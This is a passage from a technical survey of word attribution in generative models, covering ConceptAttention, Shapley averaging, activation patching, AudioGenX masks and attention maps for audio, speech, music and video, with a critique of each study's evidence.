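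| Position 1 | 0.175 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Position 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The words together get 0.25 of the weight at position 1 and 0.5 at position 2, so this table, unlike a U-Net's, shows where the image draws more on the prompt. But the map for "dog" is now only 3.5 times as strong at position 1 as at position 2, down from seven times, although no word's score has changed. Rescaling each row over the words alone would restore the old ratio but hide the totals.

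Raw attention maps can still match words to image regions well. *Seg4Diff* found strong alignment between the two in layer 9 of the model it studied. However, individual heads in that layer attended to different parts of an object, so a map from one head could show only part of it.

### Why a raw map covers only the prompt's words

With a U-Net, one can make a map for a word that is not in the prompt. The text vectors stay fixed throughout the network, so one can encode a word such as "pavement" separately, compute its key in any layer, and compare it with the image queries there without changing the picture.

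In a diffusion transformer, layer 12 receives text vectors that 11 earlier layers have already modified using the image, so the encoder's original vector for "pavement" would not match its usual input. Adding "pavement" to the prompt would pass the word through those earlier layers, but it would also change the picture. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral et al., 2025) identifies this restriction to words in the prompt as the main limitation of raw attention maps in these models.

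The changing vectors also complicate maps for words that are in the prompt. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) suggests that later layers may use the image information in these vectors as a cue. A position in layer 12 may therefore match "dog" partly because the vector for "dog" already contains information from that position. DAAM has a similar problem in late denoising steps, but in a diffusion transformer it can arise within a single step.

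### How ConceptAttention works

ConceptAttention gets around the vocabulary limit by sending extra words through the network without letting the image or the prompt read them. The user chooses $r$ concepts, each a single token such as "dog" or "sky", and T5 turns each into a starting vector. In every layer, the method computes the concepts' keys, queries and values with the weights $K_p$, $Q_p$ and $V_p$ that the network already uses for the prompt:

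$$k_c=[K_pc_1,\dots,K_pc_r],\quad q_c=[Q_pc_1,\dots,Q_pc_r],\quad v_c=[V_pc_1,\dots,V_pc_r].$$

It then joins these keys and values with those of the $n$ image patches and lets the concepts read from both:

$$k_{xc}=[K_xx_1,\dots,K_xx_n,\,K_pc_1,\dots,K_pc_r],$$

$$v_{xc}=[V_xx_1,\dots,V_xx_n,\,V_pc_1,\dots,V_pc_r],$$

$$o_c=\mathrm{softmax}(q_ck_{xc}^{T})\,v_{xc}.$$

The image and prompt tokens continue to use the joint attention formula, which contains no concepts, so the picture stays the same.

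The concept vectors must also be ready for the next layer. The method therefore updates them as the network updates prompt tokens:

$$c\leftarrow c+\alpha_1(Po_c),$$

$$c\leftarrow c+\alpha_2\,\mathrm{MLP}\big((1+\gamma)\,\mathrm{lnorm}(c)+\beta\big).$$

Here $P$ is a learned projection, MLP is a small feed-forward network, and lnorm brings the vector's entries to a standard scale. The network computes $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the denoising step and a CLIP vector for the whole prompt. All the weights come from the existing model, so the method needs no training.

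Finally, the method compares each patch with each concept through their attention outputs:

$$\phi(o_x,o_c)=\mathrm{softmax}(o_xo_c^{T}).$$

The softmax runs over the concepts at each patch, and the final map is an average over layers. Suppose a patch has the output vector (2, 1), "dog" has (1, 0), and "sky" has (0, 1). The dot products are 2 and 1, so the softmax gives "dog" a score of 0.73 and "sky" 0.27.

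Unlike attention weights, attention outputs include the value vectors, so a high dot product between a patch's output and a concept's output means that the two received similar information. This may be why the outputs give better maps, but it also means that a patch can score highly for "dog" because of information from other patches.

### Tests on photographs

Helbling and colleagues tested how well the maps outline objects in real photographs. They used ImageNet-Segmentation, which has 4,276 photographs from 445 categories, most with one central object. They converted each photograph to a latent, added noise, and passed the result through Flux-schnell. They assumed the category was known and supplied it as a concept, shortened to one token where necessary ("Maltese dog" became "dog"), along with fixed background concepts such as "grass" and "sky". A patch counted as part of the object if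 its score was above the map's mean.

They also used Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. For photographs with several classes, they labeled each patch with its highest-scoring concept. The table shows the mIoU for the main methods.

| Method | Network | ImageNet-Segmentation | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |
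| DINO attention | DINO | 69.4 | 64.3 | – |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Chefer and colleagues | CLIP | 62.0 | 57.1 | – |
| Cross-attention | Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention rollout | CLIP | 55.4 | 51.3 | – |
| TextSpan | CLIP | 54.5 | 56.2 | 38.1 |
| DAAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | – |
| Grad-CAM | CLIP | 40.8 | 44.9 | – |

The fairest comparison is with cross-attention in Flux, because both methods use the same model. ConceptAttention scores 11 points higher on ImageNet-Segmentation and 24 points higher on photographs with several classes. However, the baseline matches text queries with image keys (the text-to-image direction), so it is not the closest counterpart of DAAM.

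The lead over DAAM is harder to attribute to the method. DAAM's score rises by 17 points when Stable Diffusion XL replaces Stable Diffusion 2, so a better generator could account for much of the lead.

DINO, a vision network that takes no text, comes within 1.6 points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet-Segmentation. Separating the foreground from the background is nearly enough to score well on a photograph with one central object. Photographs with several classes better test whether a map belongs to a particular word, and on those ConceptAttention clearly leads the three other methods tested. In the published version of the paper, Helbling and colleagues compare ConceptAttention with 15 methods on ImageNet-Segmentation and extend it to video.

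### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations on ImageNet-Segmentation support the choice of attention outputs. The next table compares patches and concepts in three different spaces, again by mIoU.

| Vectors compared | Without softmax over concepts | With softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 49.9 | 59.9 |
| Values | 29.8 | 29.7 |
| Attention outputs | 65.0 | 71.0 |

The outputs perform better without a softmax than the queries and keys do with one. Performance also depends on the concepts attending to the image. When the concepts attended to neither the image nor one another, the mIoU was 35.7. Attention among the concepts alone gave 34.9, attention to the image alone gave 62.0, and the full method, which uses both, gave 71.0. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attention among the concepts pushes their vectors apart and so reduces redundancy, but they don't test this.

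Later layers produced better maps than early ones, and combining all the layers worked better than using any single layer. The main tests averaged the last 10 of the 18 layers that keep text and image separate. More surprisingly, the maps were best with a moderate amount of noise rather than with the cleanest photographs, perhaps because the network has little left to infer about a nearly clean picture. Helbling and colleagues used step 500 of 1,000 in their other experiments because it gave the best results. Choosing settings by segmentation score probably inflated the reported scores slightly, but hardly by enough to explain an 11-point gap.

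### A map of recognition

The high scores show that Flux's internal vectors distinguish a dog from grass and locate it well. They don't show that a prompt word causes a dog to appear in that place, because the dog was already in the photograph given to Flux.

Generated pictures have the same limitation. If "a dog barks while rain falls" produces a dog on wet pavement, the concept "pavement" may get a clear map even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The concept "dog" should outline the animal equally well if the prompt says "pet" instead. ConceptAttention is therefore useful for finding things the model added unprompted, but prompt attribution needs a second step. One could block the image's attention to "dog" in the prompt, generate again from the same seed, and check whether the region in the map changes.

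The segmentation tests also cover only visible things that one noun can name, so they provide no evidence about words like "barks" or "while". *I'm a Map! Interpretable Motion-Attentive Maps* (Jun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies motion words in video because earlier maps mainly targeted objects.

### How the other concepts change a map

A ConceptAttention map depends on which other concepts the user supplies. In the toy example, "dog" scored 0.73 against "sky". Adding "fur", with the output vector (1, 0.5), lowers the score for "dog" to 0.33 because the dot product of "fur" with the patch is 2.5, although the patch is unchanged. In the real method, a new concept also alters the other concepts' vectors, because the concepts attend to one another.

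*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) criticizes the maps for this dependence and proposes averaging it out with Shapley values. The method treats the concepts as players and computes the map for "dog" with different subsets of the others present. In a simplified version of our example, with the vectors held fixed, "dog" scores 1 alone, 0.73 with "sky", 0.38 with "fur" and 0.33 with both. Shapley weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3 give an average of 0.63. The calculation reuses stored vectors, so it still needs only one pass through Flux.

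They repeated the segmentation test with many more concepts, including all the Pascal VOC classes, and also ran it on COCO photographs. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Method | Pascal VOC, single concept | Pascal VOC, multiple concepts | COCO, single concept | COCO, multiple concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention | 64.5 | 47.6 | 65.6 | 35.0 |
| With Shapley averaging | 76.8 | 55.3 | 72.0 | 39.0 |

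The improvement is large for single concepts and smaller for multiple ones. Baniecki and colleagues also measure how one concept affects another's map. For concepts $i$ and $j$ among $d$ in total, the influence of $j$ on the map of $i$ is

$$\varphi_{j\to i}=\sum_{S\subseteq[d]\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{\phi_i(S\cup\{i,j\})-\phi_i(S\cup\{i\})}{(d-1)\binom{d-2}{|S|}},$$

where $\phi_i(S)$ is the map value for $i$ when only the concepts in $S$ are present. In the example, "fur" lowers the score for "dog" by 0.51 and "sky" lowers it by 0.16, which together account for the fall from 1 to 0.33. These numbers describe interactions between labels that the user added for analysis. They don't show how "dog" and "rain" interacted in producing the picture.

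### Generators that produce image tokens in order

Like AudioGen, some image generators produce discrete tokens one after another. LlamaGen, for example, places the prompt's T5 vectors before the image tokens and predicts each image token from everything before it. The text vectors can't attend to the image tokens that follow, so unlike in Flux, they don't come to contain image information. This might make the attention maps cleaner.

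Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Anchor Token Matching*, found the opposite in examples from LlamaGen. Attention from image tokens to text tokens contained little information about where things were, while attention among the image tokens reflected the layout much better. When they copied attention maps from one generation into another, as Prompt-to-Prompt does in diffusion models, the result had artifacts and distorted content. They attribute this to a mismatch between the copied maps and the new sequence. The evidence on the maps is visual, but it is a good reason to check before applying DAAM to such a model.

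*Understand Before You Generate* (2025) reports that autoregressive image models rely mainly on nearby tokens and on the conditioning input. So a word may get a lot of weight even if its map has no useful shape.

Changing the tokens themselves has been more informative. When Hu and colleagues perturbed the first 20% of the sequence, SSIM, a score for how similar two images are in structure, changed by 0.56, compared with 0.08 for a later perturbation. *Group Critical-token Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) shows the same pattern when 58 tokens are changed at a time. Early changes altered the overall structure, while changes in the middle altered only local details. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since an early change can affect every later token. Neither experiment shows which word in the prompt had the effect.

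*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) uses activation patching to connect positions in the sequence to a word. The main experiments use Janus-Pro, which produces 576 image tokens row by row on a 24 by 24 grid. The method generates images from two prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". It then copies the internal values at some image tokens from the first run into the second and checks whether the car turns red. The causal support $C_a(W)$ is the share of prompt pairs in which attribute $a$ flips when the values in token window $W$ are copied.

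Copying tokens from the beginning of the sequence flipped half the pairs after 48 tokens for one layout attribute (count or position) and after 84 for the other. Color, size and material needed 163 to 232. The choice of layer mattered much less, since copying all the image tokens flipped the color at every layer tested. Position also flipped before color and material in LlamaGen, where half the pairs had flipped after 6% of the sequence for position, 25% for color and 50% for material.

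A larger window would flip more pairs whatever its location, so Huang also compared two windows of 144 tokens.

| Attributes | First 144 tokens | Next 144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Count and position | 62% | 52% |
| Color and size | 29% | 58% |

Moving to the later window helped color and size and slightly hurt count and position. The combined difference is 39 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 78 because there were only 10 to 12 usable pairs per attribute. I find the later test on 38 new objects more convincing. Copying the color window flipped 34% of them, while copying an equally long window near the end flipped none.

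*Make It Efficient* (2025) seems to disagree. It fixed the first 5% of tokens across seeds and concluded that early tokens determine the overall style and color tone. Huang's examples suggest that both results can hold, because copying early tokens from a run with another color tinted the background but left the object in the color its prompt requested.

Huang also shows that a concept can be readable from a model's internal values without those values controlling the output. A simple classifier identified an object's color from the image tokens' internal values with 67% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. But adding the corresponding color direction to the early tokens overrode a conflicting prompt in only 27% of trials, no better than adding a random direction. Adding it throughout the sequence worked almost every time. ConceptAttention's maps also show only what is readable, so they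 need a similar test in Flux.

Huang also tested the windows by trying to repair failed images, adjusting 16 tokens chosen from the window for the failed attribute. On 280 difficult prompts, this raised accuracy from 24.6% to 46.8%. Adjusting late tokens instead gave 23.2%, and always adjusting the first tokens gave 43.6%. The windows thus predict well that late changes will fail, but using them to choose tokens works only modestly better than always adjusting the first ones.

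Patching measures the effect of one specific replacement, such as "blue" for "red", and doesn't attribute an image across all the words of its prompt. AtMan could do this if applied to the probabilities of the image tokens, but it would have the same limitations as it does for AudioGen.

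## Which words shape a generated sound, and where in it?

AudioGenX, which Kang and colleagues built for AudioGen, weakens words inside the model and measures the effect on an internal vector rather than on the probabilities of the sampled audio tokens. It does this separately for every audio token, so a word's score can change during a clip. Studies of other audio models mostly follow DAAM and read the cross-attention weights, which give a map over time alone or over time and frequency, depending on the model's latent.

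### A mask for every audio token

Before AudioGen picks audio token $t$, its layers turn the prompt and the sound so far into a vector $e_t$, from which the model computes the token's probabilities. To find the words that this vector depends on, AudioGenX multiplies the cross-attention weight of each prompt token by a number between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde g=\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\Big)\odot M_t\Big)V.$$

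The mask $M_t$ is the list of these numbers, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A value of 1 leaves a word's weight unchanged, and a value of 0 blocks the word.

AudioGenX masks attention weights after softmax. If an audio position gives "dog", "barks" and "rain" weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the mask (1, 0, 1) changes them to 0.6, 0 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7 instead of 1, so the position receives less from the prompt. AtMan changes the scores before softmax, so its weights still add up to 1. If the scores behind the original weights are 1.79, 1.10 and 0, multiplying the score of "barks" by 0.1 gives weights of about 0.74, 0.14 and 0.12. Suppressing "barks" with AtMan therefore also strengthens "dog" and "rain", while AudioGenX leaves their weights unchanged.

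A good mask should keep $e_t$ the same when applied and change it when inverted. In the example, the inverted mask is (0, 1, 0), which keeps only "barks". Kang and colleagues turn these two requirements into two losses:

$$\mathcal L_F=-\cos\big(e_t,\;\tilde e_t(M_t)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{CF}=\cos\big(e_t,\;\tilde e_t(1-M_t)\big).$$

Here $\tilde e_t$ is the vector the model computes with the mask in place, and $\cos$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If $e_t$ is (1, 1), the mask gives (1, 0.8) and the inverted mask gives (1, −0.5), the losses are about −0.99 and 0.32, which add up to about −0.67. Training adjusts the masks to minimize this total.

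A mask of all ones would probably do well on both losses, since it changes nothing when applied and blocks the whole prompt when inverted. The full objective therefore includes two penalties on large masks:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_F+\mathcal L_{CF}+\alpha L_1(M_t)+\beta L_2(M_t).$$

The penalties largely determine how many words look important. When Kang and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.001 during tuning, the average mask value rose from 0.07 to 0.51. They chose $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, partly to get masks of about the same size as those of the methods they compare with. So a value of 0.5 for "rain" is useful mainly for comparison with other values from the same settings, and doesn't mean that the word accounts for half of anything.

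The mask itself comes from a small network that reads the text vectors and the vector of the previous audio token. Kang and colleagues train it from scratch for every audio token, for 50 rounds, and its last stage pushes the values toward 0 or 1. To explain a stretch of sound from token $s$ to token $n$, they average the masks:

$$M_{s:n}=\frac{1}{n-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{n}M_t.$$

If "rain" has the values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 at three successive tokens, its score for that stretch is the average, 0.6. One of the paper's examples gives separate explanations for a whole clip and for the half-second stretches starting at 1 second and 2.5 seconds.

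Like AtMan's scores, these masks treat the earlier sound as given, so they can miss an effect that a word has through that sound.

### Keeping the important words and removing them

Kang and colleagues tested the masks on 1,000 captions from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned recordings. AudioGen made a five-second clip for each caption. They regenerated each clip with the mask applied, which keeps the important words, and with the mask inverted, which removes them, using five seeds each time. For each new clip, an audio classifier gave the probability of the original clip's top label. The table shows the average drop in that probability.

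| Method | Important words kept (lower is better) | Important words removed (higher is better) | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds, no mask | 0.128 | – | – |
| Random masks | 0.196 | 0.195 | 0.500 |
| Grad-CAM, last cross-attention map | 0.204 | 0.235 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM, vector before prediction | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.406 |
| AtMan | 0.195 | 0.222 | 0.497 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.198 | 0.229 | 0.441 |
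| AudioGenX | 0.132 | 0.405 | 0.455 |

When the prompt keeps only the words AudioGenX marks as important, the generated clips differ from the originals hardly more than clips made with new seeds do. Removing those words lowers the classifier's probability about twice as much as a random mask does. The older methods barely beat random masks in either test, and the second version of Grad-CAM does worse than random when only the words it selects are kept. AudioGenX is also well ahead on a second measure, which compares the classifier's probabilities for all labels.

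These are real effects on the sound, because the classifier scores finished audio and played no part in training the masks. But the comparison with the older methods favors AudioGenX, which trains its masks to multiply attention weights after softmax, exactly as the test does. The other methods produce scores for ranking words, which Kang and colleagues had to rescale to use as masks. A rescaled score of 0.5 halves a word's weight both when the test keeps the important words and when it removes them, whereas AudioGenX includes a step that pushes its mask values away from 0.5. Deleting the same number of top-ranked words from the prompt for every method would be a fairer test.

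The paper also claims that AudioGenX has the smallest masks, which would mean that it needs fewer words than its rivals. The table contradicts this: both versions of Grad-CAM and Chefer's method have lower average values. (Two simplified versions of AudioGenX, trained with only one of the losses, have smaller masks too, at 0.360 and 0.385, and score somewhat worse.)

The test also provides little information about timing. When Kang and colleagues replaced the separate masks with one averaged mask for the whole clip, the two scores moved only from 0.132 to 0.137 and from 0.405 to 0.402. They take this as a sign that the averaged explanation is robust. It also means that knowing when each word matters made almost no difference, at least as measured by a classifier that gives one set of labels to the whole clip.

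Training a mask for each audio token is slow. Explaining a five-second clip took 63 seconds and 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 7 seconds for AtMan. Using only one of the two losses to train the masks cut the 63 seconds to about 37.

### Thunder, birds and a missing scream

Kang and colleagues averaged the mask values of each prompt token over the test captions. Tokens that name sounds or their sources mostly came out high, and words for order and arrangement came out low. These are some of the averages:

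| Token | Average mask value | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| thunder | 0.936 | 18 |
| rain | 0.782 | 29 |
| and | 0.233 | 568 |
| loud | 0.224 | 53 |
| followed | 0.185 | 277 |
| while | 0.129 | 86 |
| then | 0.116 | 173 |

This agrees with Kreuk and colleagues' report that AudioGen, which was trained on captions with the stop words removed, does not capture temporal order. The list also contains the token "end", with 1,003 occurrences in 1,000 captions and an average of 0.382. It is probably the marker that closes each prompt. If so, scoring only the words misses part of the prompt's influence, as with CLIP's end marker in image models.

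Two further prompts asked for rain "without thunder" and "without no thunder". Both generated clips contained thunder, and the masks gave "thunder" a higher value than "without" or "without no". Kang and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few negations, and they found few in AudioCaps. The way AudioGen's captions were prepared may also have contributed. Some common stop-word lists include "without", and if AudioGen's did, removing stop words would have turned a caption about rain without thunder into one about rain and thunder. The masks help explain the failure by indicating that the output depended on the noun and was mostly unaffected by the word that reversed it.

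The masks can also reflect differences between two clips generated from the same prompt. "Birds" got a value of 0.54 in a clip with water and birds, but only 0.14 in a clip with water and no audible birds. The values for "water" were 0.98 and 0.99. This is a single pair of clips, but an explanation of a particular output should vary with that output in this way, rather than describe the prompt's average effect.

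Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Audio Open*, describe a related weakness in a diffusion model for sound. Given "A man speaking as a crowd of people laugh and applaud", it produced a man speaking over mild background noise, without laughter or applause. They used CLAP, which compares sounds with text much as CLIP compares pictures with text, to measure how well the output matched the prompt. The average score was 0.29 over all 4,875 AudioCaps captions and 0.32 over the 711 without connecting words such as "as" and "while". The connecting words may not be the cause, since captions that contain them usually name several sounds, which may be difficult in itself.

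Kang and colleagues also used their masks to edit sounds. For "Wind blows hard followed by screaming", AudioGen left out the scream, and the mask value for "screaming" was low. They set it to 0.9 between 2.5 and 5 seconds, lowered the values of some other words, and generated the sound again. A scream appeared in that interval. This is more direct evidence about timing than the classifier test, though it is again only one example. Generating without edits is equivalent to using a mask of 1 for every word, so a value of 0.9 doesn't strengthen "screaming" relative to the original run. The edit must have worked mainly by weakening those other words.

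They repeated this by hand for 30 failed clips out of 100. Fréchet audio distance, which measures how far a set of generated clips is from a set of real ones, fell from 16.85 to 2.68. The gain is large, but 30 clips are few for a measure that compares whole sets. They chose clips that had failed, so generating them again with new seeds would probably have improved the score too, and the paper gives no figure for that.

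### Maps over time and frequency

A single score for each moment cannot separate the low rumble of thunder from the chirp of a bird in the same half second. Some diffusion models also allow scoring by frequency, because they generate a compressed mel spectrogram as if it were an image, and each position in the latent covers a short stretch of time and a band of frequencies. *Auffusion* (2024), which adapts a pretrained image model to sound, reshapes its cross-attention weights into maps over time and frequency. It uses these maps to judge how well different text encoders work with the model, but does not score the maps against a known answer.

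Such a map requires a model that attends to separate words, and not all do. *AudioLDM* (2023) compresses the whole prompt into a single CLAP vector and uses it, together with the step number, to adjust the U-Net's feature maps. The paper states that the model does not use cross-attention for this, although Kang and colleagues describe cross-attention as common to text-to-audio models and list AudioLDM among them. AudioLDM has no word weights to read or mask, so only methods that change the prompt itself would work.

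Its successor, AudioLDM 2, does have cross-attention. *AIBA* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether that attention falls on the right frequencies. The method records the weights from every cross-attention layer of the U-Net, averages them over heads and pools them over the prompt's tokens. It then arranges the result by time and frequency, enlarges it to a grid of 128 time steps by 64 frequency bands, and combines the layers and denoising steps. A layer that has shrunk both axes by a factor of 8 starts with only 16 by 8 positions, so its map is coarse.

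Koh and colleagues scored the maps against templates that show which frequency bands belong to which instrument. The templates come from general knowledge of acoustics or from Slakh2100, a music dataset with a separate track for each instrument. Precision is the share of the attended region that lies inside the template, and recall is the share of the template that the attended region covers. Over all instruments, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.75. They conclude that the attention falls in musically sensible places, such as low frequencies for bass, but misses part of the wider bands.

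The pooling step casts doubt on this. For each position $q$ in the latent, the default setting takes the mean over all $K$ text tokens:

$$p(q)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar A(q,k).$$

As in the toy attention table, the weights at each position add up to one, so their mean over all tokens, $p(q)$, is $1/K$ everywhere, whether the prompt asks for bass or drums. Enlarging and adding constant maps gives another constant map, except perhaps for artifacts at the borders. Yet the paper's figures show different patterns for different instruments. A mean over all tokens cannot produce those patterns, so they may come from another pooling rule or from rounding errors magnified by scaling.

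*AIBA* also lists pooling rules that would avoid the problem. One averages only over the tokens of the instrument's name, which for "bass" would give something close to an ordinary DAAM map. But the settings given for the main experiment specify the mean.

The high scores don't resolve the matter, because Koh and colleagues give no score for a uniform or random map to compare them with. If a template covered 98 cells of a 100-cell grid, marking 75 cells at random would put 73.5 inside the template on average. That gives a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.75, almost exactly the reported values. A template that wide would be strange for bass, whose attention they place below 250 Hz, but the paper doesn't report how much of the grid the templates cover.

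The results for single instruments are also surprisingly similar. Precision ranges only from 0.980 for guitars to 0.991 for bass, and recall from 0.728 for strings to 0.782 for bass. Koh and colleagues interpret these differences as instrument-dependent trends. A simple check would have been to score each instrument's map against the other instruments' templates. If the maps follow each instrument, the map for "bass" should score much worse against the template for strings than against its own.

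A further complication is that AudioLDM 2 attends to more than words. Hugging Face's *AudioLDM 2*, a documentation page for the model's code, describes two inputs to cross-attention. One is the set of vectors that the text encoder Flan-T5 produces from the prompt. The other is a set of eight vectors that a small language model computes from the whole prompt, and none of them belongs to a particular word. When the developers removed the Flan-T5 input for a test in *AudioLDM 2* (2023), the paper behind the model, the match between text and sound became clearly worse. But even a correct map for "bass" would leave out whatever the word contributes through the other eight vectors.

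### Why the maps for Stable Audio Open came out flat

Koh and colleagues also tried their method on Stable Audio Open, a diffusion transformer. All the maps were flat, whether the prompt was about bass or drums. They attribute this to a structural incompatibility rather than an error in their implementation, saying that the model joins text tokens to the audio sequence and has no cross-attention for the method to read.

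The model's paper contradicts that explanation. According to Evans and colleagues, each transformer block contains a cross-attention layer, which carries the text and the requested length of the clip. The model places the length and the denoising step in front of the audio sequence, but not the text. Hugging Face's documentation for *StableAudioDiTModel* lists a cross-attention input size of 768. *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?* (2026), which reuses the model for another purpose, likewise describes 24 layers that attend to tokens of that size.

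Averaging over all tokens is enough to explain the flat maps, since it would flatten any model's cross-attention. The software may also have missed the relevant layers. Koh and colleagues used a rule of thumb to tell cross-attention from self-attention in models that don't label the two, and their script includes an error message for when it captures nothing.

Even with these problems fixed, the attention weights could not be separated by frequency band, because Stable Audio Open compresses the raw waveform instead of a mel spectrogram. Its latent has 21.5 positions per second, and each position holds 64 numbers that together describe all frequencies. An eight-second clip takes up about 172 positions in a single row. The attention weights can therefore give a time curve for "bass", with a resolution of about 47 milliseconds, but spreading that curve over 64 frequency bands would add a frequency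 axis that the weights don't have.

The newer *Stable Audio 3* (2026) still feeds the text through cross-attention in every block, so time curves for words should be available there too.

### One curve per word in generated speech

Mathur, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?*, made such time curves for CapSpeech, a speech generator that takes the words to speak and a caption describing the voice. They examined only the caption. Following DAAM, they averaged each caption token's cross-attention weights over heads, 25 layers and 24 steps, giving each token one number per time frame. They generated 3,520 clips by combining 120 captions, such as "a calm voice speaking", with 30 transcripts.

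The paper's main claim is that style adjectives act on the whole utterance, because their curves vary less over time. The table gives the average variance for three kinds of token, along with two other measures from the paper.

| Kind of token | Variance over time (× 10⁻⁵) | Peak divided by mean | Average weight in its strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style adjectives | 2.1 | 1.74 | 0.034 |
| Nouns such as "voice" | 7.0 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
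| Function words and punctuation | 19.2 | 1.36 | 0.108 |

Variance depends on the size of a curve as well as its shape, so tripling every value multiplies the variance by nine. Function words get about 3.2 times as much weight as style adjectives in their strongest layers. That alone would make their variance about ten times as large, and the measured ratio is nine. For nouns, the same calculation predicts a ratio of 3.2, and the measured ratio is 3.3. The difference in variance may therefore reflect little more than the low weight of the adjectives. Measures that don't depend on overall weight don't support the claim either. Style adjectives have the sharpest peak relative to their mean, and the entropy of the curves doesn't differ significantly between the three kinds of word.

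These curves don't establish that "calm" affects a whole sentence, though it may well do so, since a voice rarely becomes calm for one syllable.

Mathur and colleagues also correlated the curves with the energy of the voice from frame to frame. The correlation for "loud" was 0.64, which they take as evidence that attention connects the word with its acoustic meaning. But "nasal" reached 0.67, "robotic" 0.56 and even "calm" 0.40, and nouns averaged 0.54. A simpler explanation would be that many caption words get more weight during speech than during pauses. The correlation also would not capture a global effect, because if "loud" raised the volume equally throughout a clip, the increase would have no variation for the curve to follow.

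A better test would be to scale the weights of "loud", as Prompt-to-Prompt does for images, and measure whether the voice gets louder. Mathur and colleagues leave this kind of intervention to future work, along with a comparison to baseline attention patterns. They also note that they studied one model with artificial captions.

The changes over the denoising steps resemble those in image models. The average weight of style adjectives fell from 0.053 at the first step to 0.010 at the last, while that of function words rose from 0.086 to 0.103. Mathur and colleagues suggest that the model sets the style first and later uses function words for phrasing and timing. Setting the style first fits the evidence from images that the prompt shapes the overall layout early. The suggested role for function words is more doubtful, because any weight the adjectives lose must shift elsewhere in the prompt,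 and it isn't clear what an article or a comma in a voice description could contribute to timing.

### Melody and rhythm in edited music

Music editing offers more direct evidence of where a sound's timing comes from. In *Melodia*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to change a recording's instrument, genre or mood while keeping its melody and rhythm. They first looked for information about these properties in AudioLDM 2's attention maps, using the approach Liu and colleagues had applied to Stable Diffusion.

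They generated music from short prompts that named one of 16 instruments, 11 styles or 8 moods, and trained a small classifier to identify the named word from an attention map. With cross-attention maps, the classifier's accuracy averaged over six layers was 88% for piano, 79% for jazz and 83% for sad music. With self-attention maps, it was 27%, 20% and 33%. Random guessing would be right roughly 6%, 9% and 13% of the time.

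Yang and colleagues conclude that cross-attention maps contain rich information about musical character and are not mere weights. But as in Liu's study, the classifier may be recognizing the word's key vector rather than the sound. This shortcut isn't available with self-attention maps.

Their editing experiments are more informative. In one example, they changed drum music into violin music while copying attention maps from the original. When they copied the cross-attention maps, either in layers 8 to 14 or in all 16 layers, the result lost the original's timing and resembled violin music generated from scratch. When they copied the self-attention maps in layers 8 to 14, the violin kept the drum's beat. Copying them in all layers also preserved part of the drum's timbre.

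This differs from Prompt-to-Prompt, where copying the cross-attention maps was enough to preserve the layout of a cake. It also limits what we can infer from a word's time curve in AudioLDM 2. The curve for "drum" may peak on every beat because the beat is already there, while the rhythm may depend mainly on how the audio positions attend to one another.

The evidence on cross-attention is a comparison of spectrograms, but the self-attention result is supported by quantitative scores. Yang and colleagues tested several choices of layers on their own benchmark of 2,015 pairs of music and prompts. The scores they report for changes of instrument include the following. The CLAP score measures how well the edit matches the new prompt, and chroma similarity measures how well it keeps the pitches of the source.

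| Layers with copied self-attention | CLAP score | Chroma similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| 8 to 14 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| All 16 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Copying more layers keeps more of the source, at the price of a weaker change of instrument. For mood, copying all layers gave a chroma similarity of 0.96 and a CLAP score of only 0.28, so the edit had apparently changed very little. They chose layers 8 to 14 because these gave the best balance on this benchmark, which makes the reported advantage somewhat optimistic. (Copying maps shows that a group of layers preserves the rhythm, but not which heads do so. Activation patching of single components can narrow that down.)

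They also tried the method on Stable Audio Open, again for changes of instrument. Copying the self-attention maps raised chroma similarity from 0.12 to 0.21 and the CLAP score from 0.43 to 0.44. Self-attention therefore seems to hold some of the musical structure in a diffusion transformer too, although the edited audio still lost most of the original's pitch content.

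## Can a word be followed through the frames of a generated video?

In a video model, a word's attention map gains a time axis. The latent is a stack of grids, one for each latent frame, and the map for "dog" has a value at every position of every grid. For the prompt "a dog jumps over a puddle", the map for "dog" would ideally show a dog-shaped patch rising and falling from frame to frame.

The maps are coarse in time. CogVideoX, an open video diffusion transformer with joint attention, has an autoencoder that compresses time by the same rule as Wan's, so 49 frames become 13 latent frames. If the dog leaves the ground and reaches the top of its jump within one group of frames, both moments share one map. Tools that overlay the maps on the finished video have to stretch them to fit, so some of the smooth movement in the heat map may come from interpolation.

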